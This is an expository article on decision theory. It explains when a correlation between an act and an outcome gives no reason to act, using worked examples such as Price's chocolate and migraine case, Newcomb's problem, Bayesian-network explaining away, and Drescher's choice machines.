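# When a correlation between an act and an outcome is no reason to act: the explaining-away principle

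## Why can a correlation mislead someone who is choosing?

The explaining-away principle is a rule in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Under this principle, a correlation between an option and a good or bad outcome gives the agent no reason to act if the option does nothing to cause the outcome and something else explains the correlation. Philosophers have argued over cases of this kind since Robert Nozick published the best known of them in 1969. They still disagree, mostly because a rule that settles the easy cases gives a contested answer in a harder one.

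The philosopher Huw Price (1991) gives a simple example in *Agency and probabilistic causality*. Migraines often follow chocolate, and many sufferers give chocolate up for that reason. Price imagines discovering that an earlier bodily state makes the person eat chocolate and later causes the migraine. Chocolate looks like the cause only because it comes before the pain. *Egan and Agents* quotes Price's conclusion that "there is no point in giving up chocolate". Anyone who gives it up loses the pleasure of eating it and still gets the migraine if the state is present.

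The story is more realistic than most in this literature. The American Headache Society's *Diet and Migraine*, an interview with the physician Vincent Martin, describes how some people crave chocolate or sweets during the prodrome, the phase before the headache. Martin adds that the share of patients who are sensitive to dietary triggers is often 10% or less. Food does trigger migraines in some people, then, a complication discussed below.

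Two things are *correlated* when learning one of them changes the probability of the other. Correlation runs both ways, so if chocolate is evidence of a coming migraine, a migraine is evidence of earlier chocolate. A *common cause* is a factor that influences both the act and the outcome, as the pre-migraine state influences both eating chocolate and the migraine. Neither notion settles what anyone should do. For that, an agent needs a *means-end link*, a relation between an act and an outcome that gives the agent a reason to do the act for the sake of the outcome. Flipping a switch has this relation to the light coming on. Causation is the obvious candidate for the relation, but whether a means-end link has to be causal is disputed, so the definition leaves it open.

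*Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) distinguishes laws of association, which state how often two qualities occur together, from causal laws. As the title suggests, the distinction matters for choosing an effective strategy. How often migraine accompanies chocolate is a fact about association, but a patient who wants fewer migraines needs to know whether giving up chocolate would reduce them.

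### Two ways to value an act

An example with invented numbers shows how a correlation can mislead. Of 100 migraine-prone people, 20 are in the pre-migraine state (M) on a given afternoon, so the probability of M is 0.2. M always causes a migraine, and nothing else does. People in M eat chocolate with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.3.

| | In state M (migraine) | Not in M (no migraine) | Total |
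|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chocolate | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Abstain | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 40 people who eat, 16 get a migraine, so P(M | eat), the probability of M given that someone eats, is 0.40. Of the 60 who abstain, 4 get one, so P(M | not eat) is about 0.067. Migraines are six times as common among the eaters, which is a strong correlation. But if every shop ran out of chocolate that afternoon, 20 people would still get migraines. A person who decides to abstain moves from the upper row of the table to the lower one, but she stays in the same column, and whether she gets a migraine depends on her column.

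Suppose eating the chocolate is worth +1 to the person choosing and a migraine is worth −10. Whether eating it has the higher expected value depends on which probabilities we use.

*Evidential decision theory* is the rule to choose the act whose performance would be the best news about outcomes. It values an act A by going through the possible states S of the world and weighting the worth of each result by the probability of S given A:

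V(A) = sum over S of P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here u is the worth, or utility, of the combined result. For the chocolate:

- V(eat) = 0.40 × (1 − 10) + 0.60 × 1 = −3
- V(abstain) = 0.067 × (−10) + 0.933 × 0 = −0.67

Abstaining comes out well ahead.

Richard Jeffrey, who introduced that formula in 1965, had a good reason for using conditional probabilities in it. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates the reason with a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. Not studying is better in each state taken by itself, but the argument fails because whether he passes depends partly on whether he studies. A sum that gives "pass" the same probability on both options leaves this dependence out. Jeffrey's conditional probabilities include it, but they also include every other dependence between the act and the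 state, even one that comes from a common cause.

*Causal decision theory* is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In one standard version, the agent lists hypotheses K about how things stand independently of the choice, including what each act would cause, and weights them by their plain probabilities:

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × u(A and K)

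Eating does nothing to M, so M keeps its probability of 0.2 on both options:

- U(eat) = 0.2 × (1 − 10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1
- U(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

Eating is better by exactly 1, the value of the chocolate, whatever the probability of M. The rule also works for the student's exam, because the relevant hypotheses there are about what studying would achieve (such as "he passes only if he studies"), and studying does better on some of those.

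Evidential and causal decision theory are more alike than their formulas suggest. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes both as multiplying the value of each outcome by the probability of its state and adding the results. It says they differ in what may count as a state. Evidential decision theory requires states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal decision theory requires them to be causally independent. M is causally but not probabilistically independent of the acts, so it counts as a state only in causal decision theory.

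A causal decision theorist accepts the correlation. Someone who has just eaten the chocolate, and who knows nothing else about her condition, should now put the chance of a migraine at 40% and might sensibly go and find her painkillers. But the causal theorist *discounts* the correlation when choosing, which means giving it less weight than it has in the raw conditional probabilities, and in this case no weight at all.

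Evidential decision theory may not actually give −3, because the calculation above is for a chooser who has only the statistics. Price raised the chocolate example while defending the theory, and his reply is one of a family of arguments known as the tickle defence. Roughly, an agent who knows her own motives already has the evidence that her act would give.

### The smoking gene

Price's example has the same structure as an older one, in which a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, smoking itself is harmless, and someone who would enjoy smoking is wondering whether to start. The gene corresponds to the pre-migraine state, and the cigarette to the chocolate. Reuben Stern calls the older example "Big Tobacco's Dream" because it describes the world that cigarette companies once hoped they lived in. Another common name is the smoking lesion. An Alignment Forum entry, *Smoking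 Lesion*, calls the example needlessly confusing. The complaint is fair, because the reader has to keep ignoring the fact that cigarettes do cause cancer, which is less of a problem with chocolate.

Robert Stalnaker was probably the first to introduce the case to decision theory. He described a smoker of this kind in a letter of May 1972, which was later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. Later authors often cite a 1981 paper by Jeffrey instead. The letter also contains an early form of causal decision theory, which weights each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, this would happen" rather than by the probability of the outcome given A. Stalnaker's reason was that an act can be evidence for a desirable state without helping to bring it about, and "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason for the act.

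Stalnaker's smoker is in a more realistic position than most of his successors, because he does not know which story is true. He gives equal probability to two explanations of the statistics: either a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke, or smoking causes cancer. The chocolate numbers can show what follows from such doubt. Suppose the chooser gives probability q to the hypothesis that chocolate really does trigger migraines, at the same observed rates of 0.40 for eaters and 0.067 for abstainers, and the remaining 1 − q to Price's story. If chocolate is a trigger, the causal values are −3 and −0.67. If it is not, they are −1 and −2. Averaging the two gives

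- U(eat) = −1 − 2q
- U(abstain) = −2 + 1.33q

and the lines cross at q = 0.3. A causal decision theorist with an even split between the hypotheses therefore gives up chocolate, by −1.33 against −2. Discounting the migraine correlation entirely takes confidence that the common cause accounts for all of it. A chooser who merely suspects a common cause should discount in part. (The evidential values stay at −3 and −0.67 for every q, because the two hypotheses agree on the statistics.)

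*Decision Theory* gives an example with the same structure that doesn't involve illness. A drinker is considering a third appletini. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one, and they are also more likely to become smokers. The drink is worth 1 to him and becoming a smoker is worth −100. With those values, the evidential calculation favors declining the drink if his probability of becoming a smoker is more than one percentage point higher given that he orders it. In the migraine example, where the migraine is worth −10, the difference has to exceed ten points, and it is 33. Even a weak correlation can therefore outweigh a small, certain pleasure if the possible outcome is bad enough.

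### Newcomb's problem

In cases like these, it is enough to find the common cause and ignore the correlation. The case that Nozick published in 1969, and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, is more complicated.

A predictor with an excellent record has studied the agent, who faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor made its prediction and the boxes were closed before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

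Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. A common choice is 99%, which Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, also uses. With one dollar counted as one unit of utility, the payoffs and the probabilities given each choice are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 (0.99) | $0 (0.01) |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (0.01) | $1,000 (0.99) |

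The evidential values follow directly:

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist takes one box. With these payoffs, one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so the predictor doesn't need to be nearly infallible.

For the causal sum, let x be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Nothing the agent does now can change what is there, so x is the same for both options. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000x, and taking both is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, whatever x is. The reasoning is the same as in the chocolate calculation, with the extra $1,000 in place of the pleasure of eating.

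Stalnaker wrote to Lewis that he would take both boxes on these grounds, assuming that the choice has no effect on the past. He added that once the agent has taken both, the rational bet is that the million is not there, but on his view this bad news is no reason to have chosen differently.

Many people who find the chocolate case obvious do not find Newcomb's problem obvious. *Egan and Agents* says that the medical cases support a confident verdict and that Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem leaves more doubt. In the November 2009 PhilPapers survey of more than three thousand philosophers, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 21.3% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and the rest were undecided or gave another answer. Even critics of evidential decision theory disagree about what the problem shows. David Lewis charged the theory with an irrational policy of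 "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it.

The migraine case and Newcomb's problem look similar once the details of the prediction are filled in. *Decision Theory* supposes that the predictor examines the agent's brain beforehand. The state of the brain then influences both the prediction and the choice, just as the pre-migraine state influences both the headache and the eating. Each case has a common cause that the act doesn't affect. Under a rule that ignores every correlation due to a common cause, the migraine sufferer can eat her chocolate, but the agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes and, 99 times in 100, gets a thousand dollars. A causal decision theorist accepts that result. Someone who would eat the chocolate but take only one box needs a rule that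 discounts the first correlation and keeps the second, and that rule can't distinguish them by the presence of a common cause.

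## What does explaining away mean in a Bayesian network?

"Explaining away" is a term from research on probabilistic reasoning, where its meaning is narrower than the name of the explaining-away principle suggests. It refers to the drop in the probability of one possible cause of an observed event when we learn that another cause was present. For example, someone who hears an alarm suspects a burglar, but suspects one less after learning that there was an earthquake. This example doesn't involve a choice. To see how the pattern bears on choice, we need a way to represent both what causes what and what is evidence for what, and a Bayesian network provides one.

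A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. You can't follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. In the networks used here, arrows run from causes to effects. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, and its table gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. In the migraine example, the pre-migraine state M has no parents, so its table is the single number 0.2. One arrow runs from M to eating chocolate and another to the migraine.

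The tables are enough to fix every probability in the network, provided that a variable's parents tell us everything about it that we could learn from variables that are not its effects. This proviso is called the Markov condition. When it holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives, the probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

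P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = product over i of P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The probability that someone is in M, eats chocolate and gets a migraine is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16, which matches the 16 people out of 100 in the earlier table.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

Two arrows can connect three variables in three ways. In the table below, B is the middle variable, and A and C are connected only through B.

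| Pattern | Graph | A and C before B is known | A and C once B is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | dependent | independent |
| Common cause | A ← B → C | dependent | independent |
| Common effect | A → B ← C | independent | dependent |

(Odd choices of numbers can make a dependence cancel out, but I leave those aside in the table's entries.)

A light switch is an example of a chain. The switch lets current flow and the current lights the bulb, so the switch's position is good evidence about the bulb, but it adds nothing once we know whether current is flowing. The migraine case is an example of a common cause. Papineau (2025) gives an example of a common effect in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*. In his example, anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure but are uncorrelated with each other. Among people with the same high blood pressure, the calm ones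 will tend to be heavier, because something other than anxiety has to account for their blood pressure.

The first two rows of the table have the same entries, which makes it hard to infer causes from probabilities. As Papineau points out, if B removes the correlation between A and C, then A may cause C through B, C may cause A through B, or B may cause both. If chocolate triggers migraines by bringing on M, the structure is a chain, and it fits the earlier table exactly as well as Price's common cause does. A migraine sufferer can't work out from the table which of the two hypotheses is true. She needs other information, such as whether M came before the chocolate, or what happens when an intervention determines who eats chocolate.

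### Reichenbach's principle and screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the common cause pattern its standard mathematical form in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. His common cause principle concerns two events A and B that occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). If neither causes the other, Reichenbach held, they have an earlier common cause C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists the four conditions that C has to meet:

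- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations define *screening off*. Once we know whether C happened, learning whether A happened doesn't change the probability of B, and vice versa. We can also write the first equation as P(B | A and C) = P(B | C). The two inequalities require C to make each effect more likely.

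Together the four conditions entail the correlation. A little algebra also gives its size:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

Every factor on the right is positive, so the left side is too. The correlation is strongest when C makes a large difference to both effects and is neither very rare nor almost certain.

Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady often eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Learning that the leading lady is ill raises the probability that the leading man is ill from 0.17 to about 0.43. But if we already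 know that the food was tainted, the probability that he is ill is 0.8 whether or not we learn that she is ill.

The stage manager has to know whether the food was tainted on that particular night, not just that shared meals explain the correlation in general. Even when both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is only about 0.88, because they sometimes fall ill on the same night for unrelated reasons.

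A migraine sufferer who accepts Price's story but doesn't know whether she is in M still has a 40% chance of a migraine given that she eats and a 6.7% chance given that she abstains. The correlation remains in her beliefs because she hasn't learned the fact that would screen it off. A causal decision theorist sets the correlation aside by weighting the possible states by P(M) instead of P(M | eat), but probability theory alone doesn't justify this step. The explaining-away principle therefore needs more support than the screening-off equation if it is to justify ignoring the correlation before she knows her own state, since an evidential decision theorist can accept the equation and still reject the causal theorist's weighting.

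Knowing a common cause only roughly may not be enough either. Suppose M has a mild and a severe form, equally likely. People with the mild form eat chocolate 60% of the time and get a migraine 50% of the time, while people with the severe form always eat chocolate and always get a migraine. Within each form, eating and migraines are independent. But for someone who knows only that she has M, the probability of a migraine is 0.81 if she eats chocolate and 0.50 if she doesn't, because eating it is still evidence of the severe form. Similarly, if there are two separate common causes, learning one of them leaves the correlation due to the other.

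Philosophers have also challenged the principle itself. The Stanford entry describes a factory imagined by Nancy Cartwright, whose process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. The process causes both, and neither causes the other. Yet once we know that the process ran, the two occur together with probability 0.8 instead of the 0.64 that independence would give. Clark Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. His reply is fair if the principle is a generalization about the actual world, but it helps less if the principle is supposed to follow from what causation means. Papineau's list of apparent exceptions includes certain correlations in quantum mechanics, as well as the correlation between the water level in Venice and the price of bread in London, which exists because both have risen for two centuries. A person deciding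 whether to buy bread can ignore the Venetian water level without finding a common cause, so a rule for discounting correlations shouldn't require one.

### The burglar and the earthquake

Explaining away belongs to the third pattern. Kim and Pearl introduced the standard example in a 1983 artificial intelligence conference paper, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to say that she can hear his burglar alarm. He remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the drive home he hears a radio report of an earthquake. The report makes a burglary less likely because, in Kim and Pearl's phrase, it "explains away" the alarm.

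We can put numbers on a simplified version. Let the probability of a burglary be 0.01 and that of an earthquake 0.02, with the two independent. Either one always sets off the alarm, and nothing else does. The alarm stays silent only if neither happens, so

P(alarm) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298

A burglary guarantees an alarm, so by Bayes' rule

P(burglary | alarm) = 0.01 / 0.0298 ≈ 0.34

The alarm makes a burglary about 34 times as likely as before. Now Holmes learns that there was an earthquake. The earthquake would have set off the alarm with or without a burglar, so the alarm is no longer evidence of one:

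P(burglary | alarm and earthquake) = 0.01

If he had instead learned that there was no earthquake, the probability of a burglary would have risen to 1. Before the alarm, learning whether there was an earthquake would not have changed the probability of a burglary.

The probability of a burglary falls all the way back to its starting value because the earthquake was certain to set off the alarm. If the earthquake were a less reliable cause, the probability would stay above that value. For example, if earthquakes triggered the alarm only half the time, the probability of a burglary given the alarm would be about 0.50, and learning of the earthquake would lower it to about 0.02, still twice the starting value.

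Holmes never hears the alarm himself, and Kim and Pearl's calculations allow for that. Evidence that the alarm sounded is enough to connect its possible causes, burglary and earthquake. Suppose the neighbor phones with probability 0.9 when the alarm sounds and 0.01 when it doesn't. Her call raises the probability of a burglary to about 0.25, and the earthquake report brings it back to 0.01. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial on reading independence from such graphs, gives the general rule that a common effect connects its causes if we know the effect or something downstream of it.

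Kim and Pearl contrasted this pattern with the one Reichenbach had described, in which two symptoms of a single disease are correlated until we know whether the disease is present. In explaining away, two causes of a single symptom start out independent and become dependent once we learn of the symptom. The name caught on, and Pearl gave explaining away its own section in his 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.

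*Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (Pearl, 1988) shows what goes wrong when a reasoner ignores the direction of the arrows. Its example starts with the rule of thumb that a child who can read and write is over seven. If we hear that Joe can recite Shakespeare, we infer that he can read and then that he is probably over seven. If we hear instead that Joe's father is an English professor, we also become more confident that Joe can read, but it would be silly to conclude that he is older. The father's job and Joe's age are both causes of his being able to read, and a prediction from one cause gives no support to the other.

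### When does one cause raise the probability of another?

Learning of one cause doesn't always lower the probability of the others. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that decides which way it goes, which they called *product synergy*. The simplest version has two causes, A and B, that are independent of each other and may each be present or absent. Once we have observed the effect E, learning that A is present lowers the probability of B if

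P(E | A and B) × P(E | neither) < P(E | A only) × P(E | B only)

If the left side is larger, A raises the probability of B. If the two sides are equal, A makes no difference.

The condition follows from Bayes' rule. Given E, the odds of B are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of E's probability with B to its probability without B. This ratio is P(E | A and B) / P(E | A only) when A is present and P(E | B only) / P(E | neither) when A is absent. Explaining away occurs when the first ratio is smaller than the second, meaning that B does less to make E likely if A is already present. Cross-multiplying gives the inequality, which for the burglar alarm is 1 × 0 < 1 × 1.

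The opposite happens with a safe that opens whenever two clerks both use their keys. Otherwise, thieves drill it open 1% of the time. Each clerk is in the building with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and always uses the key when present. If we find the safe open, the probability that the second clerk was there is about 0.55. Learning that the first clerk was there raises it to 0.92, because neither key opens the safe alone. The left side of the condition is 1 × 0.01 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.01.

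Causes can reinforce each other and still explain each other away. Suppose an effect has probability 0.1 with neither cause, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.6 with both. Together the causes raise the probability by 0.5, more than the 0.4 they would add separately. But 0.6 × 0.1 is less than 0.3 × 0.3, so once the effect is observed, each cause still lowers the probability of the other. Explaining away disappears only when each cause multiplies the probability of the effect by at least as much when the other is present as when it is absent.

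Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, found a complication, which is that a third cause nobody has observed can reverse the result. In their example the third cause, X, is independent of A and B, and the effect has these probabilities:

| | Both A and B | Only one of them | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| X present | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| X absent | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
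| X unknown, probability 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The last row is the average of the other two. For anyone who knows whether X is present, A and B explain each other away, since 0.99 × 0.60 is less than 0.80 × 0.80 and zero is less than 0.20 × 0.20. For someone who doesn't know, A makes B more likely, since 0.99 × 0.30 is more than 0.50 × 0.50. So two people who agree about how the effect comes about can disagree about whether one cause counts for or against another, because one of them knows more about the background.

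One widely used model avoids this problem. In a *noisy-OR* model, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect occurs if at least one succeeds. If cause i succeeds with probability vᵢ, then

P(effect) = 1 − product over the causes present of (1 − vᵢ)

A further factor can account for causes that the model leaves out. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that once the effect is known to have occurred, the presence of one cause in a noisy-OR model never raises the probability of another, whatever the state of the unobserved causes. If the effect is known not to have occurred, the causes stay independent, because every cause present must have failed to produce it, and each fails independently of the others.

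People's judgments only partly follow the model. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence*, review experiments in which people lowered their estimate of one cause after learning of another, but often by less than the calculation requires. After asking 37 participants about several such situations, they suggest two reasons for the shortfall. People may assume that the causes reinforce each other, and some of the required changes may be too small to seem worth making. Someone who judges by intuition how far a known cause explains an event may therefore give the alternatives too much weight.

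### Which of these does the explaining-away principle use?

Mostly it uses screening off. The migraine sufferer's problem is a correlation that already exists, between eating and migraines, and learning about the common cause removes it. Explaining away in Pearl's sense works in the other direction. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated until Holmes learns of their common effect, and what he learns creates a correlation between them. (Studies that select people by a common effect create correlations in the same way.)

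Gary Drescher uses "explaining away" for a rule about choosing, which is understandable because in ordinary English we explain away a suspicious fact by finding an innocent account of it. But confusing his rule with explaining away in a Bayesian network leads to mistakes about what an agent should find out. Conditioning on more facts doesn't always weaken a misleading correlation, and if one of those facts is a common effect, conditioning on it may introduce a correlation that wasn't there.

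Explaining away in the narrow sense matters to choice in one way, because acts have causes. The migraine sufferer may eat chocolate because she is in M, or because a friend has brought her a box and is waiting for her to try one. Her act is then a common effect of M and the gift. She can't observe M, but she knows about the gift. If eating would be evidence of M, the gift ought to explain away some of that evidence.

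A noisy-OR model shows how much. Let M have probability 0.2, as before, and lead to eating with probability 0.5. Let D, the ordinary reason, have probability 0.3 and lead to eating with probability 0.9. M and D are independent, and nobody eats without at least one of them. The graph is D → eating ← M → migraine. For 1,000 people the expected numbers are:

| | People | Eat | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
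| M and D | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| M without D | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| D without M | 240 | 216 | 24 |
| Neither | 560 | 0 | 560 |

Of the 343 people who eat, 127 are in M, so P(M | eat) is 0.37. Of the 657 who abstain, 73 are in M, so P(M | abstain) is 0.11. The difference is 0.26.

If someone knows that D is present, only the first and third rows apply. In those rows 273 people eat, and 57 of them are in M, so P(M | eat and D) is 0.21. The other 27 people abstain, and 3 of them are in M, so P(M | abstain and D) is 0.11, the same as P(M | abstain). The two are equal because, in any noisy-OR model, the causes remain independent when the effect is absent. Knowing that D is present shrinks the gap between eaters and abstainers from 0.26 to 0.10, so D explains away most, but not all, of the evidence that eating gives for M.

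That can be enough to change an evidential decision theorist's choice. With chocolate worth +1 and a migraine worth −10, and with M always causing a migraine, the values are:

- Without knowing about D: V(eat) = 1 − 3.70 = −2.70 and V(abstain) = −1.11
- Knowing that D is present: V(eat) = 1 − 2.09 = −1.09 and V(abstain) = −1.11

She abstains in the first case and eats in the second, by a margin of 0.02. If a migraine were worth −11 instead, she would abstain in both. A causal decision theorist eats in all of these cases. So knowing the reason may make the two theories agree, but whether it does depends on how bad the migraine is.

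A stronger reason to eat doesn't remove the remaining correlation. As D's chance of leading to eating rises from 0.9 towards 1, P(M | eat and D) falls towards 0.20, the starting probability of M, so eating becomes almost no evidence about M. But P(M | abstain and D) stays at 0.11, so the gap between the two never falls below about 0.09. Abstaining is still evidence against M, because someone who abstained despite having every reason to eat is less likely to have had M pushing her to eat as well. The gap closes if she learns whether she is in M. It also closes if M works only by producing a craving and she can observe the craving, because the craving then lies between M and the act in the causal chain. Knowing about the gift can't close the gap, because the gift is a separate cause of eating.

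The result also depends on D being an alternative to M. Suppose that D is instead the presence of chocolate in the house, again with probability 0.3. When there is chocolate at home, people in M eat it with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1. When there is none, anyone has a 5% chance of going out and getting some. D and M now work like the two clerks' keys. P(M | eat) is 0.54 before the chooser learns that D is true and 0.69 afterwards, while P(M | abstain) falls from 0.16 to 0.03. The gap grows from 0.38 to 0.67. An evidential decision theorist who finds chocolate in the cupboard therefore has a stronger reason not to eat it than she had before she looked.

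## What is Drescher's explaining-away principle?

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who came to philosophy from artificial intelligence, tried to provide a rule that would let someone eat the chocolate but take only one box in Newcomb's problem. His view of choice grew out of his argument in *Good and Real* (Drescher 2006) that free choice arises from deterministic mechanisms. He starts from the evidential idea that an act's correlation with a good outcome counts in the act's favor. The explaining-away principle then excludes correlations that something else accounts for. Drescher treats any correlation that remains as a means-end link, even if the act doesn't cause the outcome.

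He calls this kind of non-causal link a *subjunctive means-end link*, after the grammar of "if I were to do this, that would be the case". According to Tom Clark (2006), in a review also titled *Good and Real*, the link can make it rational to act for the sake of something the agent knows is already so.

Drescher gave a shorter account in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He described the book's theory as "a modified evidentialist theory" and warned that he had intuitive arguments but no formal theory. So there is no formula for what it takes to account for a correlation, and readers have to work it out mostly from the examples.

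### The choice machine

The talk begins with a virtual world that runs on a computer. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate each later moment, so only one history is possible. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would make it fall. It compares these results according to its preferences and moves right. Drescher calls such an agent a *choice machine* and thinks people are choice machines too.

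Drescher argues, against the fatalist, that an agent can really choose its move even if that move was settled from the start. A computer adding a list of numbers really does add them, though the total was also settled from the start. In a passage of the book that Clark quotes, Drescher makes the same point about a motor, which exerts force whether or not its motion was predetermined. The agent in the virtual world gets the fruit because it compared its options. An agent that moved at random, or that sat still because the future was fixed, would do worse. Drescher therefore expects both engineers and natural selection to produce choice machines.

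One reader of the transcript objected to Drescher calling the agent's act inalterable. The laws and the earlier state of the world together rule out any other act, but it doesn't follow that another act is impossible in itself. This logic is right, but as the reader added, it doesn't affect Drescher's main argument. A choice machine only needs its act to result from the comparison.

The agent never moves left, but it has to be right about what would happen if it did. Drescher calls the relation it relies on "would be-if", and his definition of choice uses no other relation between act and outcome. The relation covers ordinary causal links, such as the one between moving right and getting the fruit, but the description of a choice machine doesn't rule out non-causal ones.

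Drescher mentions David Lewis's and Judea Pearl's formal versions of "would be-if", but says they may not be the right ones for making choices. Pearl's version shows why he would want something else. It treats an act as an *intervention*, meaning that something outside the system sets the act instead of its usual causes. Everything earlier then stays the same whatever the agent does, so a predictor's million can't depend on her choice.

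### Crossing the street

Clark reports that Drescher leads up to Newcomb's problem with an example about crossing the street safely. We can see what is at stake in such a case by inventing a careful walker. The road is clear half the time. She crosses on 95% of the occasions when it is clear and on 1% of the occasions when it isn't. For 1,000 occasions:

| | Road clear | Car coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
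| Cross | 475 | 5 | 480 |
| Wait | 25 | 495 | 520 |

P(clear | cross) is 475/480, or about 0.99, and P(clear | wait) is about 0.05. Her crossing is excellent evidence that the road is clear.

Now she reaches the curb and sees a car. Once she has seen it, her record of almost never stepping out in front of cars gives her no reason to step out, or to expect that the road will be clear if she does. She has that record because she looks first and acts on what she sees, and this time she has seen a car.

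The structure is a chain from the road to what she sees, and from there to whether she crosses. What she sees screens off the correlation, even if her eyesight is imperfect. Suppose a glance is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, and she crosses 96% of the time when the road looks clear. When it doesn't, she steps out about once in 10,000 times, through absent-mindedness unrelated to the traffic. These figures give almost exactly the table above. After a glance that shows a car, the probability that the road is clear is 0.01, and it is still 0.01 if she steps out anyway.

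Unlike the migraine, the state of the road is a cause of the act, so the principle has to cover correlations in which the outcome comes before the choice and influences it.

An evidential decision theorist who uses everything she knows will also wait, since a 0.01 chance that the road is clear is too low. But if she never crosses after seeing a car, P(clear | cross and sees a car) is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. She then can't use her own behavior to work out what would happen if she did cross. She might reason, "I only cross when it's clear, so if I were to cross, it would be clear." That generalization is true of her past, but acting on it would get her killed. A choice machine has to conclude that if she were to cross, the car would still be there. The explaining-away principle gives this answer, because her looking accounts for the correlation between crossing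 and a clear road, and she has already looked.

### The raised hand

Drescher holds that people can have a choice about some things that are already the case, though the street example seems to suggest otherwise. His raised-hand example is meant to show why.

Suppose the universe is deterministic, so that only one history can follow from its total state at any moment. Drescher defines a property P that a state has if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being raised exactly a billion years later. On a whim, he wants the state of the universe a billion years ago to have had P. He raises his hand, and that state did have P. If he had wanted it to lack P, he would have kept his hand down, and it would have lacked P.

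Drescher claims to have exactly as much choice about whether that old state had P as about whether to raise his hand. Determinism fixes both equally. He doesn't claim to have changed the past or caused anything in it. Someone who wants the state to have had P but keeps his hand down because the past can't be changed is making the fatalist's mistake.

We can compare the two decision theories by giving the whim a value of 10 and the effort of raising a hand a cost of 1:

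- V(raise) = 10 − 1 = 9 and V(keep down) = 0
- U(raise) = 10x − 1 and U(keep down) = 10x

Here x is the agent's probability that the old state had P, and it is the same in both causal sums. So the evidential theorist raises the hand and the causal theorist doesn't. The causal sum for keeping it down gives weight to a case in which the state had P and the hand stays down, which the laws rule out. (Determinism makes trouble for discounting more generally.)

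This correlation is harder to screen off than the walker's. A known fact would screen it off only if, given that fact, the old state were equally likely to have had P whether or not the hand goes up. But the laws make that probability 1 if the hand goes up and 0 if it doesn't, whatever else the agent knows. Only a fact that already settles what he will do could remove the correlation. An agent who knew such a fact would have nothing left to decide, whereas the walker can know that a car is coming and still have to choose.

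The example could be called trivial, because P is defined by what the hand does, so wanting the old state to have had P is a roundabout way of wanting the hand up. A causal decision theorist could accept everything Drescher says about P and still deny that an agent has any such choice about the money in a box.

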